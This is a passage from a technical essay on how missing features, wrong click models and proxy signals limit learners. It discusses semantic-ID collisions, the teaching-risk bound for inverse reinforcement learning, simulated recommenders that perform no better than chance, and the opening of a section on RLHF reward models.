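| Input features | The log has titles, but the learner gets only genres | No | No | Yes |
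| Hypothesis class | The learner adds a genre score and a language score | No | Yes, if it can combine the two | Yes, if one of them is the combination |
| Internal code | Two different films have the same code | Not while the code stays fixed | Not while the code stays fixed | Yes, if they change or bypass the code |

### Products that share a code

Many recent recommenders give each item a short string of symbols, called a semantic ID, and recommend by predicting the string of the next item a user will want. An algorithm usually derives the strings from item descriptions, so items with similar descriptions can end up with the same string. The recommender then has to give those items the same score.

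In *Faithful Evaluation of Semantic-ID Tokenizers for Generative Recommendation*, Zhang, Szymanski and colleagues (2026) applied two common coding methods to four public datasets and found that between 8.5% and 30.5% of items shared a code with another item. This happened even though four symbols with 256 possible values each give about 4.3 billion codes, and the largest catalogue had 47,593 items.

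The standard accuracy test hides the problem because it counts a prediction as correct if the code is correct, even when several products share that code. On a dataset of scientific and industrial products, one method put the right code in its top ten for 13.3% of users, but the figure fell to 6.5% when the researchers divided the credit among all the products with that code. On three of the four datasets, the coding method that ranked first of four on the standard test ranked last after this correction. Making every code unique by changing the last symbol where necessary, then retraining, raised the 6.5% figure to 8.1%.

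In the Yelp data, the largest group of businesses sharing a single code had 65 members under both methods. The codes came only from business names and categories, so these may well be branches of a chain with identical descriptions. If so, the inputs contained nothing to tell them apart. Adding information about which businesses attract the same customers raised accuracy on that dataset from 3.5% to 5.7%, even though every business already had a unique code.

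Another repair is to keep the codes but score items without them. *Gryphon* (Tikhonovich, Sorokin and colleagues, 2026) added a second scoring step to the recommender at a Yandex music service. The codes still produce the list of candidates, but the new step scores each track using its own identifier. With the same candidates, the share of next-played tracks that reached the top 1,000 rose from 82.1% to 85.5%. Removing the effect of shared codes accounted for about two percentage points of the gain, and correcting poorly calibrated scores accounted for the rest.

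Longer codes separate more items but are harder to predict. On one dataset in *RAGR* (2026), going from three symbols to four cut the collision rate from 0.0121 to 0.0009. A fifth symbol cut it only to 0.0007 and made recommendations worse on all three datasets. The most detailed code therefore isn't always the best. Finding out what a code has lost often takes a separate test, such as training a small model to predict the target from the code.

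### Teaching risk

Some missing features matter much more than others. *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations* (Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla, 2018) gives a measure of the harm an incomplete set of features can do. The learner in the paper uses *inverse reinforcement learning*, meaning it watches a teacher's behaviour, infers a reward that would explain it, and acts on that reward.

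Each state s of the environment has a list of k features, φ(s), and its true reward is a weighted sum of them:

$$R(s) = \langle w^*, \varphi(s)\rangle$$

The angle brackets mean multiplying each feature by its weight and adding the results. The weight vector w\* has length 1. A *policy* π is a rule for choosing actions, and μ(π) gives the expected total of each feature over time under that policy, with later steps counting for less. The policy's total reward is then ⟨w\*, μ(π)⟩.

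The learner observes Aφ(s) rather than φ(s) itself, where A is a matrix that Haug and colleagues call the learner's worldview. A might select a few of the features or combine several into one number. The learner looks for a policy π_L whose feature totals, as observed through A, match those of the teacher's policy π_T, so that Aμ(π_L) is close to Aμ(π_T).

The *kernel* of A is the set of vectors v for which Av = 0. These are the changes in the features that the learner cannot detect. The teaching risk is the largest difference in reward that an undetectable change of length 1 can make:

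$$\rho(A; w^*) = \max_{v \in \ker A,\ \|v\| \le 1} \langle w^*, v\rangle$$

Geometrically, it is the length of the projection of w\* onto the kernel, so it lies between 0 and 1. It is 0 when nothing that affects the reward is hidden, and 1 when w\* lies entirely in the kernel and the learner sees nothing that affects the reward.

Their Theorem 1 turns this into a guarantee. If the learner's feature totals, as it sees them, are within ε of the teacher's, then

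$$|R(\pi_T) - R(\pi_L)| < \frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma(A)} + \rho(A; w^*) \cdot \text{diam}\,\mu(\Pi)$$

In the first term, ε measures how closely the learner imitates the teacher in the features it can see. σ(A), the smallest factor by which A stretches any vector perpendicular to the kernel, is included because A may shrink a visible feature. If A divides a feature by 100, a mismatch of 0.01 in the learner's view can be a mismatch of 1 in the feature itself. More demonstrations and a better algorithm can bring ε, and with it the whole first term, close to zero.

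The second term contains no ε, so better imitation doesn't reduce it. Π is the set of all policies, and diam μ(Π) is the greatest distance between the feature totals of any two of them. If all policies lead to similar feature totals, a learner can't make a large error even when the risk is high.

The proof writes the difference between the teacher's and the learner's feature totals as the sum of two parts, one perpendicular to the kernel and one inside it. The perpendicular part has length at most ε/σ(A), and since w\* has length 1, it changes the reward by at most ε/σ(A). The part inside the kernel has length at most diam μ(Π), and each unit of length changes the reward by at most ρ, so this part changes the reward by at most ρ · diam μ(Π). Adding the two limits gives the bound.

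Haug and colleagues also ask how the best policy looks to the learner. Under a technical smoothness condition, they prove that if ρ is above zero, the truly best policy is not optimal for any reward that the learner can express. How far it must fall short depends on the risk. For some reward of length 1 in the learner's features, the shortfall is at most

$$\frac{\text{diam}\,\mu(\Pi)\cdot\|A\|\cdot\rho}{\sqrt{1-\rho^2}}$$

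where ‖A‖ is the largest factor by which A stretches any vector. As the risk approaches zero, so does this shortfall. As the risk approaches 1, the bound grows without limit and says nothing useful.

### Five cells in a row

A small example in the same paper shows the worst case. An agent starts in a random cell of a five-cell row and must step left or right each turn. The learner sees only whether the agent is in the middle cell.

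| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| What the learner sees | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The best policy goes right as fast as possible and then alternates between cells 4 and 5, for a long-run average of 0.75 per step. Its mirror image goes left and alternates between cells 1 and 2, for an average of −0.75. The first crosses the middle when it starts on the left, and the second when it starts on the right, so on average they visit the middle cell equally often and equally early. The learner therefore cannot tell them apart, and it may learn the worst policy even if it matches the best one perfectly on the features it has.

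The learner can recognise only the middle cell, whose reward is zero, so all the weight lies in the kernel and the teaching risk is 1. When discounting is slight, the gap between the two policies is about 95% of the bound, which is the largest gap that a risk of 1 allows for policies this far apart.

No nonzero reward for the middle cell would make the best policy look best. If the reward is positive, the agent should keep returning to the middle, and if it is negative, an agent that starts on the left should stay there.

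A teacher who knows about the problem may do better by demonstrating worse behaviour. Suppose she goes to the middle and then alternates between cells 3 and 4, which averages 0.25. The only other non-random policy that looks the same to the learner alternates between cells 2 and 3 and averages −0.25. The worst outcome is now much milder, but the teacher has given up the chance of 0.75.

A new feature is a better repair if she can supply one. A feature that indicates when the learner is in cell 5 lowers the risk from 1 to about 0.77. A feature that indicates which side of the middle the learner is on, also a single number, lowers it to about 0.32.

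### Which distinctions, not how many

The same thing happens in an example small enough to calculate by hand. Suppose a viewer's enjoyment of a film is 0.8 times how funny it is plus 0.6 times how well acted it is, so w\* = (0.8, 0.6), which has length 1.

If the learner sees only how funny a film is, the undetectable changes are changes in acting. One unit of acting is worth 0.6, so the risk is 0.6. If the learner sees only the sum of the two features, it can't detect a change that raises one and lowers the other by the same amount. Such a change of length 1 moves each feature by 1/√2, and the risk is

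$$\frac{0.8 - 0.6}{\sqrt 2} \approx 0.14$$

The next table also gives Theorem 1's guarantee for a learner that imitates to within ε = 0.1, when the feature totals of any two policies differ by at most 10.

| What the learner sees | Undetectable change | Teaching risk | Largest possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funniness only | Acting | 0.6 | 6.1 |
| Funniness plus acting | One up, the other down | 0.14 | 1.5 |
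| Funniness minus acting | Both up together | 0.99 | 10.0 |
| Both features separately | None | 0 | 0.1 |

The first three learners each receive one number, and their risks range from 0.14 to 0.99. By the same reasoning, a learner with 99 of 100 features can have a risk of 0.9 if the missing feature has a weight of 0.9.

This suggests adding whichever new feature lowers the risk most. Haug and colleagues tried this in 100 random gridworlds with 100 underlying features, where the teacher could choose from 70 randomly generated features. It clearly beat adding features at random. A method that simulated the learner's training for every candidate feature did slightly better, but took far longer and required knowing the learner's algorithm. Both methods require someone to know w\* already, so they are more useful to a teacher who knows the target than to an engineer who is trying to find it.

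The experiments also showed that the guarantee is usually pessimistic. Learners with quite high risks often performed well, particularly when later rewards counted for nearly as much as early ones. A learner then only needs to identify one good place, even a distant one.

### A learner that can only add

A third viewer, Carla, enjoys Spanish comedies and Korean thrillers but not Spanish thrillers or Korean comedies. The service now knows every film's genre and language. It scores each genre and each language, then adds the two scores for each film.

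| | Spanish | Korean |
|---|---|---|
| Comedy | 1 | 0 |
| Thriller | 0 | 1 |

Because the service adds a genre score to a language score, the two diagonals of its table must have the same total, since each contains both genres and both languages once. Carla's diagonals total 2 and 0. If she has seen equally many films of each kind, the additive scores with the smallest squared error are 0.5 in every cell, so the service can't rank anything for her. Nothing is missing from the log or the inputs, and another million films won't change the result.

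The hypothesis class contains scores that would serve Carla well. If comedies and Spanish films each earn one point and the others none, Spanish comedies rank first with two points, and she enjoys all of them. These scores wrongly rank Korean thrillers last, but a service that shows only its top choice would get no evidence of the error. A learner that minimises prediction error on a balanced log misses this solution, but one that adjusts its scores according to how well its top recommendations do could find it.

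Teaching risk covers this case too, if one treats the missing combination as a missing feature. Let g be +1 for comedies and −1 for thrillers, and let l be +1 for Spanish and −1 for Korean. Carla's enjoyment is then

$$0.5 + 0.5\,gl$$

The constant doesn't affect any choice, so the only weight that matters is the one on the product gl. The additive learner has g and l as features but not gl, and its risk is 1.

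The fix is to supply the product as a new column or to use a model that can form it. Either option can add many numbers to estimate. With 20 genres and 30 languages, an additive model has 49, whereas a model with a separate score for each combination has 600, many of them for combinations a viewer has rarely seen. The additive model may also be good enough. If another viewer enjoys 90% of Spanish comedies, 60% of Korean comedies, 50% of Spanish thrillers and 30% of Korean thrillers, the additive fit is off by 2.5 percentage points on each figure but ranks all four kinds correctly.

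### Wrong features that cost almost nothing

Experiments show that the damage can be small. In *Reward-Estimated Hypergradient for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Black-Box Follower*, Kusaka, Kudo and colleagues (2026) simulated a building with eight zones and two controllers. A "leader" sets the insulation and airflow, and a "follower" responds by running the heating and cooling. The leader doesn't know the follower's reward, so it infers one from the follower's behaviour and uses it to predict how the follower will respond to the next change.

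The follower's true reward penalises the squared temperature deviation in each zone, with weights from 0.1 for the corridors to 30 for a VIP office, plus a small penalty for using the controls. The researchers gave the leader's reward model various wrong sets of features and recorded the leader's own score, where closer to zero is better.

| Leader's model of the follower's reward | Leader's score |
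|---|---|
| Correct features | −129.6 |
| Squares only, when the true reward also has products of different zones' temperatures | −128.4 to −129.5 |
| Three weights fixed at wrong values (1, 1, 1 instead of 8, 3, 8) | −129.9 |
| Two unnecessary features added | −131.8 |
| Five unnecessary features added | −130.9 |
| Three largest weights fixed at their true values | −141.4 |
| None: the leader ignores how the follower will respond | −153.2 |

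Each condition had three or five runs (the paper gives both numbers), and the standard deviations for the leaders that modelled the follower were between 0.9 and 2.5. The 0.3 difference between the correct model and the one with three wrong weights is therefore well within the noise.

Those three weights make up a third of the total weight on temperature, so they mattered in the follower's reward. But the researchers had picked the features that varied least in the follower's behaviour, and their method already ignores directions in which the data hardly vary. A large error in the weight of a feature that barely changes has little effect on predictions.

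The missing products are the same kind of limit as Carla's, and they did no measurable harm either. That comparison is looser, because the reference score of −129.6 comes from a building whose true reward had no products. The leader's score also depends on how well the optimisation goes, as well as on the model's features. A leader with the exact true reward, products included, scored between −155.8 and −171.4 because its calculations became unstable.

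Fixing the three largest weights (30, 8 and 8) at their true values did more harm than fixing the two 8s and a 3 at false ones. Kusaka and colleagues attribute the harm to restricting which weights the leader can adjust. Another possible reason is that their method does well partly by recovering a flatter reward than the true one, and fixing the VIP office's weight at 30 prevents some of that flattening.

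### What the linear theory leaves out

Teaching risk accounts for how much a hidden feature is worth, but not how much it varies. Suppose every film is as well acted as it is funny. A learner that sees only funniness still has a risk of 0.6, but it never makes a mistake, because no two films differ in acting alone. It succeeds only while this correlation holds. If the service starts seeking out the very funniest films, it may find some that are badly acted, as in the extremal form of Goodhart's law.

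The theory also assumes that both the reward and the learner's view are linear, and Haug and colleagues leave other cases to future work. In a linear view, a change that is undetectable in one place is undetectable everywhere. This isn't true of semantic IDs, because a coding method may give two 3D printers the same code but give different codes to two others that differ in exactly the same way. No single list of hidden directions can therefore describe what the code loses.

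A learner may fail to find the right answer even when it has every feature it needs and its hypothesis class contains that answer. Tien and colleagues trained a simulated robot to scratch a patient's itch, using a reward model with all the relevant low-level inputs. Even with 52,326 comparisons, the robot succeeded only 1.3% of the time, against 97% for one trained on the true reward. More data and a larger reward model didn't solve the problem, but adding an input that recorded whether a scratch had occurred improved performance dramatically. The model could already have computed that from its other inputs, so improvement after adding a feature doesn't prove that the learner lacked information.

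Research on search engines has run into the same difficulty. Many of them represent each document and each query as a vector of d numbers and return the k documents whose vectors best match the query's. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, proved that if some query can retrieve every possible set of k documents out of n, with a clear gap in score between those documents and the rest, then

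$$\binom{n}{k} \le \left(1 + \frac{1}{\gamma}\right)^d$$

where γ is half the required gap. With γ = 0.1 and a million documents, retrieving every set of 100 takes at least 425 dimensions, and every set of 1,000 takes at least 3,296. Most web-scale systems use fewer than 1,000. They also built a dataset, LIMIT, out of very simple queries such as who likes apples, and leading models did badly on it.

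The number of dimensions is probably not what limits most search engines. Few of them need to return every possible set of results, and *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (2026) proves that the dimension needed for vectors of the highest possible quality grows only logarithmically with the size of the data.

In *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard* (2026), Wikum, Mishra and colleagues tested the explanation directly. They took existing models' document vectors for 20 datasets and searched, for each query, for the vector that would retrieve the most correct documents. On nearly all the datasets, these ideal vectors retrieved at least 95% of the correct documents. The query vectors that trained models produced rarely retrieved more than 50%, and often less than 25%. On LIMIT, one fine-tuned model retrieved every correct document for the queries it had trained on but 6.8% for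 new queries, although all the correct documents had appeared in its training. A model that stores several vectors per text, which lets it match individual words, retrieved 99.8% for new queries.

Wikum and colleagues also constructed a retrieval task that a small neural network could perform perfectly with the right weights. They proved that any learner that relies on aggregate statistics of its training data, including common forms of gradient training, needs exponentially many of those statistics to do noticeably better than chance. The network already has enough dimensions and features to perform the task, so adding more would not address the difficulty of learning the right weights.

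## A recommender that learns no better than chance

The simulated film service that Zobel and colleagues built fails in two ways, matching the two versions of Ana's case. It misinterprets a viewer's clicks in the first experiment, while in the second it interprets them correctly but has no category for what the viewer likes. The study's two best-known findings come largely from different experiments. One is that a learner can do no better than chance, and the other is that its own figures can look excellent while it is failing.

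### The service

The service sorts its films into 100 categories, numbered 0 to 99. In each round it picks 20 categories, shows one film from each and records which films the viewer clicks. It has only one viewer, starts with no information about her and never receives anyone else's clicks.

Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues introduced the model in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2019) to study how recommendations can change people's interests. Their simulated viewer considers each item on a list separately, and her interest in a category rises when she clicks on an item from it and falls when she doesn't. Zobel and colleagues keep her tastes fixed, which rules out changing tastes as a cause of failure.

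The service estimates how much she likes a category by dividing her clicks on it by the number of times it has appeared. It then has to balance *exploitation*, which means showing the categories with the highest click rates, against *exploration*, which means trying others in case the estimates are wrong. The study uses two standard learners that do this:

- An *epsilon-greedy* learner shows 20 random categories with some small probability and otherwise shows the 20 with the highest click rates. In this version the probability of exploring shrinks over time, roughly in proportion to one over the number of rounds.
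- An *upper confidence bound* (UCB) learner adds a bonus to each click rate and shows the 20 highest totals. In the version that Jiang and colleagues use, the bonus is √(2 ln f(t)/n), where n is the number of times the category has appeared and f(t) grows slightly faster than the number of rounds t. Rarely shown categories get the largest bonuses, so the learner keeps returning to them.

As a baseline, the researchers simulated a viewer who clicks on a film exactly when she likes it. She likes 75% of the films in half the categories and 50% in the rest, so the best possible list averages 15 films she likes and a random list averages 12.5. The epsilon-greedy learner averaged 14.95 after 1,000 rounds, and UCB seemed to reach that level sooner. Both learners work when their signal model is right, although Zobel and colleagues point out that many users wouldn't wait through 1,000 lists for good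 recommendations.

### A viewer who clicks until she finds something

The next viewer likes only one category and doesn't know what it is called. The researchers' example is foreign-language dark romantic miniseries. She can't tell from the list which titles she will like, so she clicks on each in order until she finds one she likes or reaches the end. The service still treats every click as approval.

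Suppose she likes category 5, and the service always displays films in order of category number. An early list might contain categories 2, 5 and 31, followed by 17 higher-numbered ones. She clicks on 2, doesn't like it, clicks on 5 and stops. Categories 2 and 5 now have click rates of 100%, and category 31 has 0%. If the next list contains 2 and 31 but not 5, she clicks on all 20 films, and category 31's click rate rises to 50%.

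Categories after 5 get no clicks in any list where 5 appears. The viewer always clicks on categories 0 to 4 because they come before 5, so they have perfect click rates even though she dislikes everything in them. When she clicks on one film and then another, that is evidence that she did *not* like the first, but the service counts the first click in that film's favour.

In the long run, the service estimates that she likes six films on every list (one from each of categories 0 to 5), but she likes only one.

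She likes one film on each list, which is the most she could like, because a list never has more than one film from a category. A random list would include category 5 only a fifth of the time. For this viewer, the service therefore recommends five times as well as chance, and as well as possible by the study's measure. Its only error is in estimating its own performance. The measure does ignore the bad films, up to five each time, that she has to get through.

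She might learn to skip the first five films. Zobel and colleagues reply that the service would then lower the click rates of categories 0 to 4 and move category 5 up the list, into the part she had learned to skip.

### Why the service stops showing category 90

The recommendations themselves fail if the viewer likes category 90. The study's Proposition 3.2 assumes that the service breaks ties between click rates in favour of the lower-numbered category. If the liked category's number is greater than the length of the list, the service eventually stops showing that category except when it explores.

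The proof follows from the order of the list. Categories 0 to 89 always come before 90, so each has a click rate of 100% from the first time it appears. Category 90 also has a click rate of 100%, because the viewer clicks on it whenever she sees it. Exploration keeps introducing new categories, so eventually at least 20 categories below 90 have click rates of 100%. The tie-break then fills the list with those and leaves category 90 out, even though the service's estimate for it is right, because so many wrong estimates are equally high.

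The service now estimates that she likes all 20 films on every list, but her true satisfaction falls towards zero as the service gradually stops exploring. A random recommender would show category 90 in one list out of five.

Exploring at a constant rate helps surprisingly little. If the service explores in 10% of rounds, category 90 appears in a fifth of those, or 2% of all rounds, which is a tenth as often as under random choice. It may also take a while to appear at all. Proposition 3.1 gives the expected number of rounds until the service first shows the liked category:

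$$E[\nu] = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\ \prod_{j=1}^{k-1}\left(1 - p_j\,\frac{20}{100}\right)$$

Here p_j is the probability that the service explores in round j, and each product is the probability that the category has not appeared before round k. If p_j is always 10%, the sum is 50 rounds. With 1,000 categories and the same length of list, it would be 500. A service that never explores has a one-in-five chance of including the category in its first list. If the first list leaves the category out, the service will never show it, because the first 20 categories all get perfect click rates and stay on the list.

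### A viewer with four liked categories

Liking exactly one category is extreme, so the researchers also simulated a viewer who likes 88% of the films in category 3, 62% in category 26, 54% in category 45 and 92% in category 77. She too clicks down the list until she finds a film she likes. By their analysis, the service ends up showing the first 20 categories, of which she likes only category 3. She always clicks on the films from categories 0 to 3, and 12% of the time she dislikes the film from category 3 and also clicks on the other 16. The service therefore estimates that she likes 4 + 0.12 × 16 = 5.92 films per list, when the true figure is 0.88.

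The next table compares the three viewers. The figures for random lists, and the best possible figure of 2.96, follow from the study's numbers.

| Liked categories | Service's estimate of liked films per list | True figure | Random list | Best possible list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 | 1 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 90 | 20 | 0 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 3, 26, 45 and 77 | 5.92 | 0.88 | 0.59 | 2.96 |

The service's estimate is far too high for all three viewers, but random choice does better for only one of them. Zobel and colleagues write that it would also do better for the third viewer, because a random recommender would keep showing categories 26, 45 and 77. A random recommender would keep showing them, but each of the four categories would appear in only a fifth of lists, so the expected total is 0.2 × 2.96, or 0.59.

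One could object that this viewer stops at the first film she likes, so the service should be judged by whether she finds one at all. By that measure, it succeeds 88% of the time, compared with about 48% for a random list and 99.8% for the best list. This puts the service well ahead of chance, and closer to the best list than it appears in the table.

### How much depends on the order

The result for category 90 depends on how the service breaks ties. Suppose it chose at random among the categories with perfect click rates but still displayed them in numerical order. Category 90 would then be one of 91 tied categories and would appear in 20 out of 91 lists, or 22%, which is about as good as chance and much better than zero. The study's pseudocode breaks ties at random, although the reported result matches breaking them in numerical order.

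The researchers also report that satisfaction went to zero under UCB. This is surprising because the bonus in Jiang and colleagues' formula favours whichever tied categories have appeared least, so category 90 should eventually appear.

Shuffling the order in which films appear on the page solves the problem. Every other category then sometimes appears after category 90, goes unclicked and loses its perfect click rate. Because category 90 keeps its perfect rate, it rises to the top and stays there. Zobel and colleagues acknowledge that shuffling works, but note that it may take longer than is realistic.

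Even then, the service would find the best option, but its estimate of the values would be wrong. If category 90 is equally likely to be anywhere on a list of 20, the viewer clicks on 10.5 films on average before she stops, and the service counts them all as liked when she likes only one.

Order matters in a similar way to services that suspect their clicks are biased. Many companies predict clicks by adding a score r for the item to a score b for its position on the page:

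$$P(\text{click on item } d \text{ at position } k) = \sigma(r_d + b_k)$$

where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke (2025), in *Unidentified and Confounded?*, show what goes wrong if each item only ever appears in one position. One can add any amount to the score of a position and subtract it from the scores of the items shown there, and every click probability stays the same. The clicks then can't separate how appealing an item is from how prominently it was displayed. The ambiguity shrinks to a single constant if enough items appear in more than one position to link all the positions together, and similar items in different positions can do nearly the same job. Once Zobel and colleagues' service has settled on categories 0 to 19 in numerical order, no category ever changes position.

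### Reading the same clicks correctly

The recommender fails in this first experiment because its signal model is wrong. The service has a category for exactly what the viewer likes, and anyone who knows how she browses could identify it from her clicks.

Researchers had modelled such behaviour long before the study. *A Dynamic Bayesian Network Click Model for Web Search Ranking* (Chapelle and Zhang, 2009) describes a person who reads down a page of search results, clicks on those that look attractive and stops when one satisfies her. Each result has one probability of attracting a click and another of satisfying the person who clicked. Their product is the probability that someone who looks at the result will be satisfied by it.

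In a simplified version, people never give up before they are satisfied. The last click on a page is then the satisfying one, so the service can estimate how satisfying a result is by counting how often a click on it was the last.

When the list includes category 90, this rule works for the viewer who likes it. It fails when she reaches the end of a list without finding that category, because it counts the last film as having satisfied her. Category 99 would even get a perfect score, since it is last on every list that includes it and she clicks on it only if category 90 is missing.

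Chapelle and Zhang found a similar problem in real searches. Their original model gave undeserved credit to the last result people clicked before moving on to the next page. When they treated clicks on links at the bottom of the page, such as "next", as a sign of dissatisfaction, the model's rankings agreed better with those of human assessors.

The film service could learn the viewer's taste by counting only the lists on which she stops before the end, which she does only at category 90. About 87% of the random lists that contain category 90 also contain a later category for her to leave unclicked, so about one random list in six would reveal her taste. This would require no new features or kinds of data, but the service would have to know that she browses this way and likes only one category.

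*DCM Bandits* (2016) presents a learner for people who click on several results and stop when satisfied. In its model, the chance that a click ends the search depends on the item's position, not on the item itself. The learner would estimate that every film attracts this viewer, but it could not record which ones satisfy her.

The model with separate satisfaction is now easy to use. Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke (2025) included it among ten click models in their open-source library *CLAX*. They trained models from the library on data from more than a billion search sessions in about two hours on one graphics processor.

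None of this would help engineers who never considered that someone might browse this way. Zobel and colleagues' argument is about such unanticipated behaviour, and they also claim that no automatic method could discover the failure.

### A liked category that isn't on the list

In the second experiment, the service has the right signal model but lacks a relevant feature. The viewer likes films from Spain, Mexico or Colombia, but the service categorizes films by genre, such as drama and comedy. She clicks on a film exactly when she likes it, so the number of clicks correctly measures her satisfaction.

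Here the service instead gives each category a weight w, which starts at 0.5 and rises by one with every click. It fills each of the 20 places on the list by drawing a category at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and the same category can fill several places. A category's first click triples its weight, from 0.5 to 1.5, so categories that happen to be clicked in the first few rounds appear much more often afterwards.

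The researchers' settings imply that each category holds 50 films, and at the start she likes 25 of them. She doesn't watch anything twice, and the service replaces each film she clicks with a new one, which she has a 50% chance of liking. On average, a click therefore lowers the share of liked films in a category by one percentage point. Films she ignores stay, so the categories slowly fill up with them.

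If p is the probability of drawing a category and s is the share of its films that she likes, then the expected changes in one round are

$$E[\Delta w] = 20\,p\,s, \qquad E[\Delta s] = -0.01 \times 20\,p\,s$$

The same product appears in both equations, so the clicks that raise a category's weight also use up the films she likes in it. The weight never falls, so the service keeps favouring the categories it has depleted the most. Zobel and colleagues compare the service to a predator that depletes its prey.

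They compared this learner with a recommender that ignores clicks and draws every category with equal probability. Over 100 runs, the learner received fewer clicks on average than the random recommender. A UCB version gave similar results.

The random recommender also runs out of good films. The share of liked films in each category falls by 0.2% of its current value per round, so it halves after about 350 lists. In this model, a category can supply 50 liked films in all (the original 25 plus 25 that arrive as replacements), so the whole service can supply about 5,000. Both recommenders approach that total if the viewer stays long enough, but the learner takes longer because it keeps returning to categories with few liked films left.

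Random choice is also a strong baseline here. *Rotting bandits are not harder than stochastic ones* (2018) studies learners whose options get worse with use. If a learner knows the current value of every option, its best policy is to pick the most valuable one each time. Here all the categories start out equal and lose value as the viewer clicks on their films, so that policy spreads the recommendations evenly, and random choice does roughly the same. A learner with only these categories therefore can't do much better than random choice.

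### Replacing every film shown

The researchers also tried a version in which depletion isn't permanent. The viewer gives each film on the list a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and the service then replaces all 20 films, whether she liked them or not. The expected change in a category's share of liked films is now

$$E[\Delta s] = \frac{20\,p}{M}\,(0.5 - s)$$

where M is the number of films in the category. If the share is below one half it tends to rise, and if it is above one half it tends to fall. For the random recommender, Propositions 3.3 and 3.4 establish that in large categories the share settles at its starting value, with small and approximately normal fluctuations around it. An average list then has ten films she likes.

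The weighted learner still did slightly worse than random choice. It was sometimes ahead, but never for long. If, by luck, she likes most of a category's films on one list, the category gains weight but loses several good films, and the service replaces about half of those with bad ones. If she dislikes most of them, the category gains little weight and its stock improves. The learner therefore chooses categories that have just got worse slightly more often. The UCB learner did about as well as random choice.

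The service's own figures are accurate in both versions. When its categories run out of good films, its click count falls too. The wildly optimistic estimates come from the first experiment, where the clicks didn't mean what the service assumed. In the second, the only problem is that the clicks don't show how much better the service could do with a language label.

### When the categories are uneven

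In the second experiment, as in Ana's case, the viewer likes the same share of films in every category (here one half), so the learner has nothing to learn. It fails to beat chance because of that choice of numbers.

Suppose instead that she likes 80% of the films in half the categories and 20% in the other half, as might happen if the service buys its dramas mainly from Spain and its comedies mainly from Korea. If we ignore depletion, a random recommender still picks a film she likes 50% of the time. A learner given only the categories can find the better half and reach 80%. A service also given each film's language would reach 100%.

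The learner from the second experiment would improve fairly quickly. Its weights grow in proportion to clicks, so the better categories come to outweigh the others. By a rough calculation, about 76% of its recommendations would be films she likes after some 65 lists.

| Share she likes in each half of the categories | Random choice | Best use of the categories | With language labels |
|---|---|---|---|
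| 50% and 50% | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| 60% and 40% | 50% | 60% | 100% |
| 80% and 20% | 50% | 80% | 100% |
| 100% and 0% | 50% | 100% | 100% |

The service lacks the same feature in every row, but this lowers its performance by anywhere from 50 percentage points to zero. The teaching risk is 1 in every row because it doesn't account for correlations between hidden and visible features. Zobel and colleagues simulated the first row. Their result is correct for that row, but a real service would probably fall further down the table, since films in a given language are rarely spread evenly across genres.

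The comparison would be more complicated if the service didn't restock the better categories with equally good films. It would eventually have to recommend films from the other categories, and a learner whose weights never fall would be slow to switch.

### How often this happens

All these results come from simulations of one viewer at a time. Zobel and colleagues don't test their service on real people. They also don't give it data from many users, which might narrow the representational gap.

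They anticipate objections of this kind. They write that their aim is to show that such problems can arise, and a different recommender might have them in a different form. They also accept that developers can fix any particular limitation they know about. The viewer who likes category 90 is a convincing example, and one such example is enough to support a claim about what can happen.

The study's broader thesis is that this risk exists wherever people use proxies, because any description of human behaviour leaves something out. In a related argument about search engine testing, Zobel says there is an innate gap between a system's measured scores and people's satisfaction (abstract in BCS IRSG's *The Limits of Batch Assessment of Retrieval Systems*). Every system may well have such a gap, but it doesn't follow that the gap is usually large.

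Real search data suggest that the viewer who clicks down the list is realistic. Chapelle and Zhang found that people tend to work down a page in order, since only about 3% of search sessions had clicks out of sequence. Their model also predicted clicks best when it assumed that an unsatisfied person goes on to the next result 90% of the time.

But accounting for satisfaction barely improved their rankings. When they ranked results only by how often people clicked after looking, a standard measure of agreement with human assessors fell by just 0.5%, which was not statistically significant. In the improved model that included clicks at the bottom of the page, it fell by 1.2%. For most web searches, then, the results that attracted clicks were largely the ones that satisfied people. But these figures are averages over many people, and the rankings could serve someone with Ana's tastes or unusual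 browsing habits very badly without noticeably changing the averages.

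## Human judgement as the signal

Clicks are a by-product of browsing, but chatbot developers usually ask people to judge directly, by showing them two answers to the same question and recording which one they prefer. The target is the quality of an answer, and the proxy signal is the choice. Developers fit a function, called a *reward model*, to many such choices, then train the chatbot to give answers that score highly on it. Researchers call this procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

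### Fitting a reward model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example in which someone asks who the president of South Africa is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking the latest sources, and the annotator preferred that answer. The usual signal model for such choices, which Bradley and Terry proposed in 1952, is

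$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where r(x, y) is the unobserved reward of answer y to question x. Two answers with equal rewards each win half the time. An answer that leads by 1 wins 73% of comparisons, and one that leads by 2 wins 88%.

To build the reward model, engineers usually take a pretrained language model, remove its last layer and add one that outputs a single number. The rest of the network turns the question and answer into a long list of features (4,096 of them in LLaMA 7B), and the new layer takes a weighted sum. Training then looks for the reward function that makes people's actual choices as probable as possible:

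$$\hat r = \arg\max_r \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sigma\big(r(x_i, y_{w,i}) - r(x_i, y_{l,i})\big)$$

Here y_w is the answer the annotator preferred and y_l is the one she rejected. If only the last layer's weights can change, training is logistic regression on the differences between the two answers' features. Two answers with identical features then always get the same reward.

As Liu and colleagues point out, the formula depends only on differences in reward, so adding the same amount to every reward doesn't change its result. If people only compare answers to the same question, the added amount can even differ from question to question. This doesn't affect which answer the chatbot should give, but it is a problem for a developer who compares average scores across questions to find the topics that the chatbot handles badly, because the human comparisons don't measure differences in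 reward between questions.

### Which ambiguities matter

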